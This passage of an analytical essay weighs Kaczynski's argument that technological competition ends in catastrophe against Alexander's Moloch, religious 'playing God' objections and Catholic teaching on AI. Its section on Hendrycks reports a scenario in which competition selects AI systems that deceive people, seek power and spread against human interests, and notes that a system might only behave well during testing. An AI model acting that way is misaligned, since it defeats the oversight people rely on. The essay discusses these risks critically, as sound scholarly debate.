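Kaczynski accepts that such rules sometimes work. He writes that elaborate schemes for solving society's problems "never, never, never are carried out successfully", but he calls the international agreement to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a clear success. He says this was possible because the chemicals had little economic importance and industry could find substitutes. He expects similar efforts to fail with fossil fuels because every industrial economy relies on them. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that success depends on the cost of restraint, which can fall as substitutes improve.

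### Is the outcome inevitable?

Kaczynski doubts that global rivals could agree on more demanding restraints, and points out that the leading powers have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons. A national government can force everyone to pay taxes, but there is no world government to force the great powers to accept restraints.

Kaczynski cites the account of the ancient Maya in Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) as a probable real instance of his forest kingdoms. The same book describes how Japan's Tokugawa shoguns ended the wars between rival lords and then stopped the destruction of the country's forests. Once one authority could bind all the lords, sparing trees no longer meant losing a war. Kaczynski could reply that Japan was sheltered from foreign competition, and that the arrangement ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853. Even so, the Tokugawa peace lasted for more than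 two centuries, though he thinks such an arrangement should break down from within.

Kaczynski's use of natural selection also has a problem. He argues that selection works inefficiently among a few global systems, so they won't evolve mechanisms like those that keep a body's cells from competing. But if selection is that inefficient, it can't reliably make those systems reckless either. He could answer that they became reckless earlier, when there were many more competitors. That would be convincing if organizations passed on their character as animals pass on genes, but a new government or board can reverse its predecessor's policy within a year.

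The final step, from fierce competition to a dead planet, has the least support. The second proposition describes the direction in which selection pushes, but not how far. Kaczynski argues that "intuition tells us" the rivals will tear the world apart, and that any other outcome is extremely difficult to imagine. His closest geological comparison is a release of carbon dioxide about 56 million years ago, which he says raised average temperatures by about 5°C. He acknowledges that it caused no mass extinction, but replies that humans are releasing the gas much faster. The faster release is a good reason for alarm, but it doesn't prove that complex life will end.

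Kaczynski finds some support in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have detected no signals from other civilizations even though there should be many. Kurzweil thought it implausible that they had all destroyed themselves. Kaczynski answers that they could have if the same process operates in all of them. But he had also called the usual estimates of how many exist wildly overoptimistic, and if technological civilizations are very rare, their silence is much less surprising.

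At the start of the book's second chapter, Kaczynski says that he is going out on a limb and that rational disagreement is possible. But fifteen pages later he writes that modern technology combined with rapid communication has made the destruction "inevitable". He shows a danger that would be hard to remove but gives no way to estimate how likely it is.

### Kurzweil and technological immortality

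Kurzweil expects competition to lead to a much better outcome. In a 2024 talk quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he said that by 2029 medical progress would give diligent people an extra year of life for every year that passed, and later more than a year. In part of the second chapter, which also circulates separately as *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), Kaczynski considers three kinds of immortality: preserving the body, merging it with machines, and copying the mind into a computer. He doubts that a mind can ever be copied accurately, but he grants all three for the sake of argument.

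He then asks who would pay for them. He says governments and companies look after people who are of no use to them because they still need useful people, who would resent a system that threw them away when they grew old. Once machines do all the useful work, the system no longer needs to keep anyone loyal. The machines would only have to make better technical decisions than people at a lower cost, even if they couldn't understand art or hold a conversation.

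Kaczynski argues that merging with machines only delays the problem. Competition would replace each biological part as soon as an artificial one offered better value, and would remove any emotions that got in the way. An uploaded mind would have to change until it had nothing in common with a human one. He adds that if technical change keeps accelerating, as Kurzweil predicts, systems will displace one another faster, so even these altered descendants should expect short lives.

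This is a serious objection to the assumption that whatever is technically possible will be available to everybody. But Kaczynski treats almost any burden of supporting humans as fatal, and the table above shows why the size of the burden matters. A rival that gave up only 0.2 percentage points of growth to look after people would still hold 49% of the total after 30 rounds. The burden could also shrink, since a machine economy might grow a thousandfold while the number of people stayed the same. Kaczynski's best reply would be that people take up land and sunlight that machines could use. He makes a similar argument about wild species, which he expects to lose their habitats to solar panels.

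Kaczynski also compares belief in a coming Singularity to a religion, which he calls "Technianity", with the believers as the elect and the Singularity as their Judgment Day. The comparison may help explain why some people find the prediction attractive, but it is not evidence for or against it.

### The same argument in writing about AI

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), apparently independently. He takes the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice something they value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his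 filter off earns $999 while the rest earn $699, so the others copy him until nobody earns anything.

Alexander's argument, like Kaczynski's, doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. His essay adds an explanation of why competition hasn't already ruined the world: resources have been plentiful, physical limits restrict what competitors can do, competitors often have to please customers or voters, and people sometimes coordinate. He fears that technology will weaken several of these protections. He hopes that a superintelligence with human values, which he calls a Gardener, will become powerful enough to end the competition.

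Kaczynski would expect the Gardener to split into factions, because the parts of any large system have their own interests, shaped by selection. Officials in an empire do have such interests, but engineers might be able to build a machine whose parts all share one goal. Alexander's hope therefore depends on solving alignment and on keeping the machine's goals from drifting as it copies and changes itself. It also requires people to accept a single ruler with no rival to check it.

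Other writers think Alexander exaggerates the danger. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the outcome. The blogger Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, points to the many good things that survive in a competitive world and argues that real competition is rarely perfect. In the lake example, a few public-spirited farmers could make a large difference if they were willing to enforce a fine. Switching off a filter gains a farmer $299, so a $300 fine would remove the temptation, though such fines are much harder to impose on a nuclear power.

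Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied Darwinian reasoning to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions better than the states and corporations Kaczynski described, because developers can copy a successful system exactly, alter it and release a new generation within months. Companies and armies under pressure to compete would adopt whichever systems performed best, and Hendrycks expects these to include systems that deceive people, gain power and put their own spread ahead of human interests.

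In Hendrycks's scenario the machines may flourish after humans lose control, whereas Kaczynski expects the machines to perish too. Hendrycks also doesn't treat the outcome as settled, and he proposes designing AI systems with better motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development has so far resembled dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones. This weakens the claim that competition must produce selfish machines, but breeders can select only for what they can observe. A company that can't distinguish an obedient system from one that merely behaves well during testing may copy the wrong one. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced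 without human supervision could be very dangerous.

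## Religious objections to playing God, from Frankenstein to the Singularity

Kaczynski and Hendrycks based their warnings on predictions, whereas people who accuse scientists of "playing God" often object to the act of making life or minds in itself. This *overreach objection* is that the maker takes a role that belongs to God or nature. People can mean at least four different things by it, only some of which depend on religious belief.

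### What "playing God" can mean

In the most plainly religious version of the objection, the power to give life or mind belongs to God alone. In a hadith, a saying that Muslims attribute to Muhammad, God tells image-makers to bring their creations to life on the day of judgement, which they cannot do. The Qur'an describes Jesus breathing life into a clay bird, but with God's permission (3:49). On this view, giving life or mind without God's permission is wrong, however well the result behaves. The idea has no obvious place in Buddhism, which has no creator god. An atheist could appeal to nature instead of God, but would then have to explain why people should respect a natural order that includes diseases such as smallpox.

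Another complaint is that people lack the wisdom to foresee what their creations will do. Believers can contrast human makers with an all-knowing God, but nonbelievers can make the same complaint. Its force depends on how badly people have predicted the effects of similar inventions and on whether they could undo a mistake.

Critics also accuse makers of pride, the sin that popes find in the builders of the Tower of Babel. Atheists can dislike arrogance too, but an engineer's pride doesn't determine whether a machine is safe. For people who don't consider pride a sin, it matters mainly because proud people are more likely to ignore warnings.

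People may also treat the product as an idol, giving something they made the trust or worship they owe to God. Psalm 115 mocks idols for having mouths that cannot speak. A machine that answers questions could therefore be a more tempting idol. The secular equivalent is giving a machine authority that nobody has shown it deserves.

| Complaint | Where the wrong lies | Does it need belief in God? | Would proof that the machine is safe answer it? |
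|---|---|---|---|
| Only God may make life or minds | In the making | Yes, or a belief that nature has similar authority | No |
| People can't foresee the results | In acting without enough knowledge | No | Yes |
| The maker is proud | In the motive | No | No |
| The product is an idol | In how people treat it | Only in its strict form | No, and people might trust the machine more |

### Frankenstein

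Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) is the story people most often cite as a warning against overreach. In the popular reading, the student Victor Frankenstein does what no human should do when he gives life to dead matter, and disaster is his punishment. Shelley gives this reading some support. Victor warns the explorer who rescues him against aspiring "to become greater than his nature will allow". In her introduction to the 1831 edition, Shelley wrote that any human attempt to mock the Creator's work would be horrifying.

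But the plot supports a different reading at least as well, in which Victor's fault is abandoning what he made. He runs away as soon as the creature opens its eyes, because he finds it hideous. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a poor family, and it gathers firewood for them at night. It turns violent only after they and everyone else it meets drive it away, and it tells Victor that misery made it a fiend. The French sociologist Bruno Latour applied this reading to technology in general in *Love Your Monsters* (2011), arguing that people should care for their technologies as they care for their children.

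These readings lead to different advice about AI. If Victor's crime was creating the creature, researchers should never try to build a mind, however well they would care for it afterwards. If his crime was abandoning it, they may build one, but they have to supervise and correct it, and treat it decently if it can suffer. On this second reading, a company that released a powerful system and stopped monitoring it would be repeating Victor's mistake.

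The reading that faults Frankenstein for abandoning his creature assumes that kindness would have kept it good. That is plausible in the novel, because the creature has human sympathies from the start. An AI might not have any, and treating it kindly would not give it any. Following Latour's advice with a superintelligence would still require solving alignment.

A later episode is closer to the modern debate than either reading. The creature asks for a female companion and promises that they will leave for South America. Victor nearly finishes her, then tears her to pieces. He reasons that she has promised nothing, that she might be worse than her mate, and that their children might make the existence of the human species "precarious and full of terror". This is an argument about existential risk, based on what he cannot predict or undo rather than on any divine prohibition. The creature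 takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and then his wife. Shelley leaves readers to decide whether Victor chose rightly. Victor himself remains unsure about ambition. As he is dying, he tells the explorer to avoid it, then adds that "another may succeed".

### The golem and Norbert Wiener

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a figure of earth or clay that somebody brings to life. The Babylonian Talmud tells how the sage Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to the man, got no answer and told him to return to his dust. It also tells of two other rabbis who created a calf every Friday and ate it (Sanhedrin 65b). The Talmud later says that such an act is allowed, unlike forbidden sorcery (67b). These passages give little support to the idea that only God may make living things.

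The artificial man that Rabbi Zeira destroyed could not speak. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not count towards the ten men that Jewish law requires for public prayer. He noted that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the man if doing so had been murder. A machine that talks fluently would pass Rabbi Zeira's test, so a rabbi who wanted to exclude it would need another reason.

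A medieval story retold by the historian Gershom Scholem is more hostile to golem-making. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead. The golem scrapes away one letter, leaving "God is dead", and explains that once people can create as God does, others will honour them and forget God. The story is a warning about pride and idolatry, and the golem does no harm. Stories of a golem that runs out of control came later. The best known is about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, though storytellers attached it to him long after his death in 1609.

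In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of Loew's golem. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He thought that a person who builds a machine that learns to play games acts as a limited creator and might lose to his own creature. He did not consider this a sin, and he saw studying such machines as a legitimate part of human curiosity.

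Wiener thought the sin was in how people used the machines. He compared it to simony, the buying and selling of church offices and sacred powers. For a believer, the power in consecrated bread is good, and a sorcerer sins by turning it to his own advantage. Wiener thought people did the moral equivalent when they used automation only for personal profit, or to start a nuclear war. He also made a secular version of the complaint about idols. He described a "gadget worshiper" who admires machines because they are fast and obedient, and who hopes to escape responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective.

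Wiener's most influential argument was that learning machines would follow instructions as literally as the talisman grants wishes in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In the story, a couple wish for £200. A man from the factory then tells them that their son has died in an accident and hands them £200 in compensation. Wiener thought that if an army programmed a machine to win a war game, the machine would pursue victory even at the cost of exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had made survival part of the definition of victory.

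Wiener also explained that such mistakes are usually less serious in ordinary life because people normally get what they want in stages, compare each result with what they hoped for, and can turn back. They lose that chance if engineers build the checking into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener did not think fail-safe devices were enough, because engineers can design them only for dangers they already recognize. He preferred to combine people and machines. A translation program, for example, could offer several versions of each sentence and leave an expert to choose.

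Modern language models are less literal than the monkey's paw. They learn from vast amounts of human writing and can usually infer that a parent who asks for money also wants the child to live. But a machine can recognize what people want and still pursue something else if its training rewarded that. Wiener's problem therefore remains, and his account of it doesn't depend on belief in God or magic.

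### Genetic engineering as an earlier test

In June 1980, the United States Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium that an engineer had altered to break down oil. A few days later, the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference wrote a joint letter of protest, warning that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before". Most of the letter dealt with practical matters, such as who would control the new organisms, who would bear the harm and whether companies would put profit first. They pointed out that a government can withdraw a dangerous chemical but may be unable to recall a living thing that reproduces. They wanted public oversight and new patent rules, but did not ask for a ban.

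In *Splicing Life* (1982), the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine tried to establish what "playing God" meant. It asked the three organizations to appoint scholars to explain the theology. None of them argued that gene splicing was wrong in itself. They described humans as co-creators with God, with a duty to use their powers for human benefit and responsibility for the results.

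The commission then examined several possible meanings:

- **Awe.** Some people use the phrase to express wonder and unease at how much scientists now understand. This is not an objection to the research.
- **Interference with nature.** Doctors interfere with nature whenever they prescribe glasses. If "nature" means the laws of physics and biology, nobody can break them, and some believers would consider it arrogant to think that anyone but God could.
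- **Creating new forms of life.** Breeders crossed species long before gene splicing, when they produced mules and tangelos.
- **Lack of wisdom.** People may not know enough to predict what they are creating or to cope with it.

The commission considered the last of these the "rational kernel" of the objection. It concluded that gene splicing was acceptable in principle, but it wanted especially close scrutiny of changes that patients would pass on to their children and was wary of attempts to enhance healthy people.

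This analysis works well against the claim that crossing species is always wrong, but less well against the claim that minds are a special case, since a mule is not a person. The commission came close to this issue when it discussed partly human creatures that people might breed as slaves. The intelligence that made them more useful than other animals would also make it harder to justify owning them. The same problem would arise for a conscious AI. But the problem is how people treat what they make, so it doesn't show that making such beings is forbidden.

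In June 1983, about 75 people, most of them religious leaders, went further and signed a resolution calling for a ban. The Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983) reports the resolution's central claim that no individual or group has the right to make such decisions for all future generations. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* describes the target more narrowly as the engineering of human germline cells, which pass genes to descendants. The signers ranged from Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning Sojourners. A secular reader could accept much of their argument, because future generations cannot consent to being experimented on.

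Other Christians defended genetic engineering on religious grounds. Lewis Bird of the Christian Medical Society called humans "vice-regents of God on Earth", and Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering?* quotes him as saying that their stewardship of creation includes reshaping living things.

Gene-editing rules still differ roughly where the commission had asked for more scrutiny. In 2023, American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells, while many countries still ban edits that children would inherit. Mistakes in inherited edits can spread further, and an AI that could copy itself would carry a similar risk.

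### Religious opinion on enhancement and AI

In March 2016, the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,726 American adults about technologies that might improve healthy people (Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac, 2016, *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*). The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.2 percentage points. The researchers grouped people by religious commitment, using a three-question index. The table gives the share of each group who said that a technology would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line that people should not cross.

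| Religious commitment | Gene editing to protect babies from disease | Brain chip to improve thinking | Synthetic blood to improve strength and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64% | 65% | 60% |
| Medium | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Low | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The differences are large, but more than a third of the least religious group also objected to brain chips, so religious belief can't be the only reason people object. Among all respondents, 47% considered synthetic blood appropriate if it brought people up to their own peak abilities, but only 28% if it took them far beyond any known human. A simple rule against altering God's work would not obviously distinguish between these cases. In Pew's focus groups, some people answered the charge of playing God by saying that God intended humans to make the most of their abilities.

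Religious commitment also does not predict opposition to every ambitious technology. In *How religious commitment affects people's reactions to medical advancements*, Funk told Bryan County News that only a handful of scientific issues divide Americans strongly along religious lines. In Pew's 2013 survey on radical life extension, religious people differed only slightly from everyone else.

In September 2025, Lifeway Research, a Christian polling organization, surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend church at least monthly. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on their religion, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of the rest. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that Barna Group, another Christian pollster,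 found widespread fear that AI would take God's place. Yet 48% of practicing Christians in the same research trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth*.

People outside the churches have similar reservations about AI as a religious adviser. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73% of about 5,000 Americans surveyed by Pew wanted AI to play no part in advising people about their faith. These answers mainly concern spiritual authority, as does the complaint about idols. They don't show how many believers think it wrong to build a machine mind, so we can't compare them with the 2016 figures to identify a trend.

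Some religious leaders have objected to superintelligence in particular. In May 2025, the American evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in favour of AI tools that cure diseases, but against autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They accepted the technology's benefits and objected mainly to the loss of control, as the 1980 letter did.

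### Is the Singularity a substitute religion?

Kaczynski's joke about "Technianity" has a more scholarly counterpart in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. The book compares the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the saved would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Kurzweil and Moravec's hope that people will leave their weak biological bodies and live on as software.

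The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that engineers inherited a religious ambition from medieval monks, who believed that the useful arts could help restore the likeness to God that Adam had lost. According to Noble, many engineers stopped noticing where this ambition came from.

Religious transhumanists welcome the connection between technology and religion. The Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise the dead. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, connect enhancement with their church's teaching that humans can become like God. If these believers are right, God wants people to use technology to overcome death, and those who reject this as overreach are mistaken about their duty.

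Critics have also compared people who warn about AI to religious believers. They argue that the warnings must repeat an old myth because they involve prophets, a day of judgement and a small group who understand what is coming. This resemblance alone does not show that the warnings are a myth, since a real catastrophe would also involve widespread death and a few people who had predicted it.

The resemblance counts as evidence against a warning only if false warnings have a religious shape more often than true ones do. Suppose 90% of false warnings and 60% of true ones have it. Someone who initially gave a warning a 20% chance of being true should lower this to about 14% after noticing the resemblance. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a large difference between true and false warnings would justify only a small change of mind. Someone who has studied the arguments about machines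 directly should change their mind even less.

The failure of all past prophecies of the end is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody could be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would see a perfect record of failure in any case. Dated predictions of lesser events are a fairer test, and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine failed it. A believer who kept moving such dates without giving a reason would deserve suspicion.

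The comparison applies at least as much to people who expect AI to abolish death and poverty, since Geraci's main examples were optimists. A critic who uses it to dismiss fears about AI can't consistently trust those optimistic predictions.

### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, reverses the usual religious objection. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as "legionnaires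 of the Antichrist".

The insult rests on Thiel's expectation that a future ruler will win power by talking constantly about catastrophe. Frightened people would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, without looking closely at its terms. That government would stop dangerous science, and nobody could escape from it or compete with it. According to the Catholic Herald (2026), Thiel thinks new inventions prevent this by keeping power divided among rivals, so a society that is too frightened to invent drifts towards a single ruler. He also sees AI as the only promising way out of stagnation, according to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work.

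Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026 and has published two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, says that the newer essay presents the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who harmonizes regulations. Thiel doesn't accuse the legionnaires of knowingly serving the Antichrist. Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. That resemblance is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it, just as a likeness to religion doesn't refute a warning about AI. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that nobody can discuss in good faith whether a rule is a good one if the people who propose it are servants of the Antichrist.

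Thiel's sources don't clearly support his picture of a Luddite Antichrist. He relies on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a humanitarian who brings peace and gives each church what it wants. But Solovyov's Antichrist also has a magician who has mastered the latest Western science and uses it to bring down fire from the sky. Solovyov, who had earlier praised Fedorov's plan to raise the dead, did not oppose invention, and he did not imagine that evil would oppose it either. Thiel also cites Revelation 13:16–17, where nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. In the preceding verse, the beast's helper gives breath to an image so that it can speak, and has everyone who refuses to worship it killed. A preacher could use that verse to argue that AI itself is the idol.

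He also describes his opponents inaccurately. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky wants governments to halt one line of research, not science as a whole. An international agreement to halt it would need inspections and penalties, but the agreement to protect the ozone layer did not require a world state.

Thiel has a serious point even without the theology. A world tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived it. People who propose global controls on AI should explain how they would prevent the controllers from becoming such a tyranny. But Thiel's remedy, rapid invention, would create the single ruler he fears even without a treaty if the first company or government to build a superintelligence could stop everyone else from building one.

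## Catholic teaching on technology and artificial intelligence

By the time Thiel lectured in Rome, popes had been criticizing modern technology for decades. They object mainly to people deciding how to live by what is most efficient, and they don't treat invention itself as a sin. Much of their argument comes from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born priest and philosopher who grew up in Germany.

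### Guardini and Francis on power

In letters from Lake Como in the 1920s, Guardini compared a sailing boat with a steamer. A sailor has to work with the wind and water, whereas a steamer's crew can largely ignore them. Guardini saw factories bringing the same change to the country around the lake, and it saddened him. Then a man he was talking to told him angrily that the region would have to stay poor, and its people emigrate, to satisfy Guardini's romantic needs. Guardini admitted the man was right.

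Guardini therefore wanted Christians to accept industry and bring it under moral control. After the Second World War, he returned to the problem in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) and *Power and Responsibility* (1951). In a passage from the second book, included in a talk for ISCAST, an Australian organization for Christians in science, he argues that people resemble God in their capacity for power, and that nobody can be human without exercising it. On this view, people can't escape the dangers of technology by renouncing power, so they have to learn to use it responsibly. Guardini thought modern people had never been taught to do this, but it is less clear who he thought would teach them. The Swiss theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar, who wrote a book about him, thought he never fully reconciled Christianity with the modern world.

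In *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), Francis (2015) applied Guardini's ideas to the environment. He had studied Guardini in Germany (Hemrick, 2015, *Guardini's thought seen in Laudato Si'*). Francis criticized what he called the *technocratic paradigm*, the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit decide personal, social and economic questions. He wrote that people who think this way treat nature as shapeless material and try to extract everything they can from it (106), then run the rest of society on the same principles (107).

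Parts of *Laudato si'* resemble Ellul's work. Francis writes that it is hard to do without technology and even harder to use it without submitting to its "ironclad logic" (108). He also thinks that seeking a separate technical remedy for each environmental problem hides how the problems are connected (111). But he adds that technology shapes society in ways that suit "certain powerful groups" (107), which is closer to Noble's history of machine tools. The difference matters because people can oppose a powerful group, but nobody is in charge of technique as Ellul describes it.

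Francis concludes that people are still free to limit and direct technology (112). He gives the example of cooperatives of small producers that choose cleaner methods and a less consumerist way of life. He wants people to slow down, but says that nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age (114). The cooperatives show that a few people can live differently, but they don't stop a larger competitor from polluting. Francis doubts that laws alone could stop it, because people in a corrupt culture will see them as arbitrary obstacles (123). His hope therefore depends on a change of heart across a whole society, and a few cooperatives are slight evidence that such a change is possible.

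### What the Vatican said about existential risk

In January 2025, two Vatican departments applied this teaching to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that Francis approved. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI can perform tasks but cannot think (12). In this view, human intelligence involves a body, relationships with other people and a desire for truth, so a machine that gives the right answers imitates only part of it.

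*Antiqua et Nova* discusses existential risk in its section on war. It describes machines that can kill on their own as a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and reports that some AI researchers fear such systems could threaten humanity's survival. It says this danger "demands serious attention" (101), but calls misuse by malicious people more immediate and pressing, because past atrocities show what people do with power (102).

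That history is good evidence about people, but it includes no machine more capable than its makers, so it can't be used to judge how large the risk from one would be. The note also connects the danger to weapons, while the machine that Good imagined could be dangerous even if nobody armed it. The note comes closer to his problem when it says that people may lose some control over AI systems as these learn more independently (45).

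*Antiqua et Nova* calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place, and it also describes an idol that seems to speak as more seductive than a silent one. It argues that because people build AI and train it on what other people have made, those who worship it are really worshipping humanity (105). This argument works well against someone who looks to a chatbot for the meaning of life, but it doesn't apply to the gradual, sensible dependence on machines that Kaczynski expected.

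### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is the fullest Catholic statement on AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and industry, and published it on 25 May.

Leo organizes his argument around two building projects in the Bible (7–8, 90). At Babel, people with one language and one plan build a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up unable to understand one another. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah finds the walls in ruins, consults the families who live there, and gives each a section to rebuild. Leo accepts building itself but objects to a project that leaves out God and imposes one design on everybody. Thiel also fears a single power that directs everyone, but he expects it to come from people who restrain technology. Leo is more worried about the private companies that develop technology,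 which can have more resources than many governments (5).

Leo repeats Francis's account of the technocratic paradigm and says that it reduces people to "mere cogs" in a system that seeks ever greater efficiency (92). AI can make this worse. A bank's program for judging loan applications has to measure some things and ignore others, so somebody has made a moral choice before the bank uses it. He therefore rejects the idea that AI is neutral and that only its uses can be good or bad (104). He also worries that nobody will answer for the decisions. If an algorithm looks objective, anyone it excludes will find it hard to object (103).

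Leo XIV calls current AI systems more "cultivated" than "built" (98). Developers choose the data and the training method, but they do not design every detail of the resulting system, and even they only partly understand how it works. Leo adds that anything people say about AI may soon be out of date.

Leo is nevertheless firm that AI systems do not understand what they produce, though they imitate some functions of human intelligence, often faster than people can perform them. In his view, they also have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no conscience (99). He believes that understanding requires a life of relationships, choices and mistakes, which a computer program doesn't have. His claim therefore doesn't depend on knowing the inner workings of these systems, which remain unknown. Someone who thinks that understanding consists of the right kind of information processing would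 deny that it requires such a life, and would want to know what researchers find inside these systems.

Leo says that caution, and sometimes slower adoption of AI, is a form of care for humanity, because technology is developing faster than the laws and institutions that might govern it (106). He asks for legal frameworks and independent oversight, and warns against letting those who control the data and computers present their plans as inevitable.

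Leo also thinks alignment is not enough. Even if developers could give a machine good values, a small group would have decided which values counted as good, and everyone else would have to live with them (107). He wants people to debate these values openly and hold them to shared standards of justice. But he believes some moral truths hold whatever people think (133), so he can't mean that a majority should simply decide. He would presumably object to an AI that treated disabled people as less valuable, even if most voters had approved it.

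Leo's criticism is about whose goals the machine should have. Researchers who fear a misaligned takeover ask whether anyone can reliably give it goals at all. If nobody can, a fair debate over its values will not protect people. Leo's condition therefore supplements technical work on alignment rather than replacing it. His wording allows for this, since he objects to people being satisfied with alignment alone.

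Leo's call to "disarm" AI (110) goes beyond banning autonomous weapons. He wants companies and governments to give up the way of thinking that has them racing to build more powerful algorithms and collect larger datasets in order to dominate their rivals. He also denies that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and he wants to free AI from monopoly control so that many communities and cultures can shape it. He states that disarming AI does not mean rejecting it.

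### The argument from human limits

Leo XIV also criticizes transhumanism, along with posthumanism, which in its radical forms looks forward to humanity turning into something else (115–117). He accepts technology that relieves suffering, but objects to viewing human beings as a product that needs improving. He argues that this view makes it easier to regard some lives as less useful or worthy, and to justify sacrificing the weakest in the name of progress.

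Leo bases this partly on what people gain from their limits. They learn compassion by caring for those who are ill or old, and many discover who their friends are, or turn to God, when they fail or lose someone (119). He writes that eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire (120). The Christian tradition also includes a hope of becoming "more than human", but through God's grace rather than engineering (127–128).

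The danger that Leo describes is real, since eugenicists did pass from wanting to improve humanity to sterilizing people they considered inferior. But people can want to improve human beings without thinking less of those who aren't improved. Parents who vaccinate a child do not think less of children who catch measles. Even if some limits are valuable, we still have to decide which ones to keep. People could agree with Leo that it is right to relieve suffering and wise to accept that we are finite, and still disagree about a drug that added thirty healthy years to life. People who have no religion also disagree about whether a world without such limits would be worse.

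### Where Leo and Kaczynski differ

Leo's account of technology has enough in common with Kaczynski's that a reader might wonder why their conclusions are so different.

| Question | Kaczynski | Leo XIV |
|---|---|---|
| Is technology neutral? | No. An optional technology can change society until people have to use it | No. Every tool contains choices about what to measure and what to ignore |
| What does it do to people? | The system regulates their behaviour to suit its own needs | Efficiency becomes the measure of everything, and people become cogs |
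| What do people most need? | To attain their own goals with some autonomy | Love and relationships, above all with God |
| Is it bad to depend on others? | Yes, when large organizations control the essentials of life | No, but those with power must answer for how they use it |
| Can people redirect technology? | No, because reforms do not last | Yes, through conscience, law and institutions |
| What should they do? | End the industrial system | Share control of technology and sometimes slow it down |

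Kaczynski and Leo disagree about what makes a human life go well, a more basic question than reform. Kaczynski regards dependence on large organizations as a loss of freedom, while Leo considers dependence a normal part of life, since it gives other people a reason to care for us. Leo can therefore accept hospitals, power grids and a good deal of AI, provided that the people affected have a say in how they work.

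This difference shows in Kaczynski's scenario of a kind elite that owns the machines and looks after everyone else. Kaczynski objects that people would no longer have serious goals to work for. Leo would object to a few people deciding how everyone should live, and he would have less to object to if the public controlled the machines. Public control wouldn't satisfy Kaczynski, because a single voter among millions has almost no control over the result.

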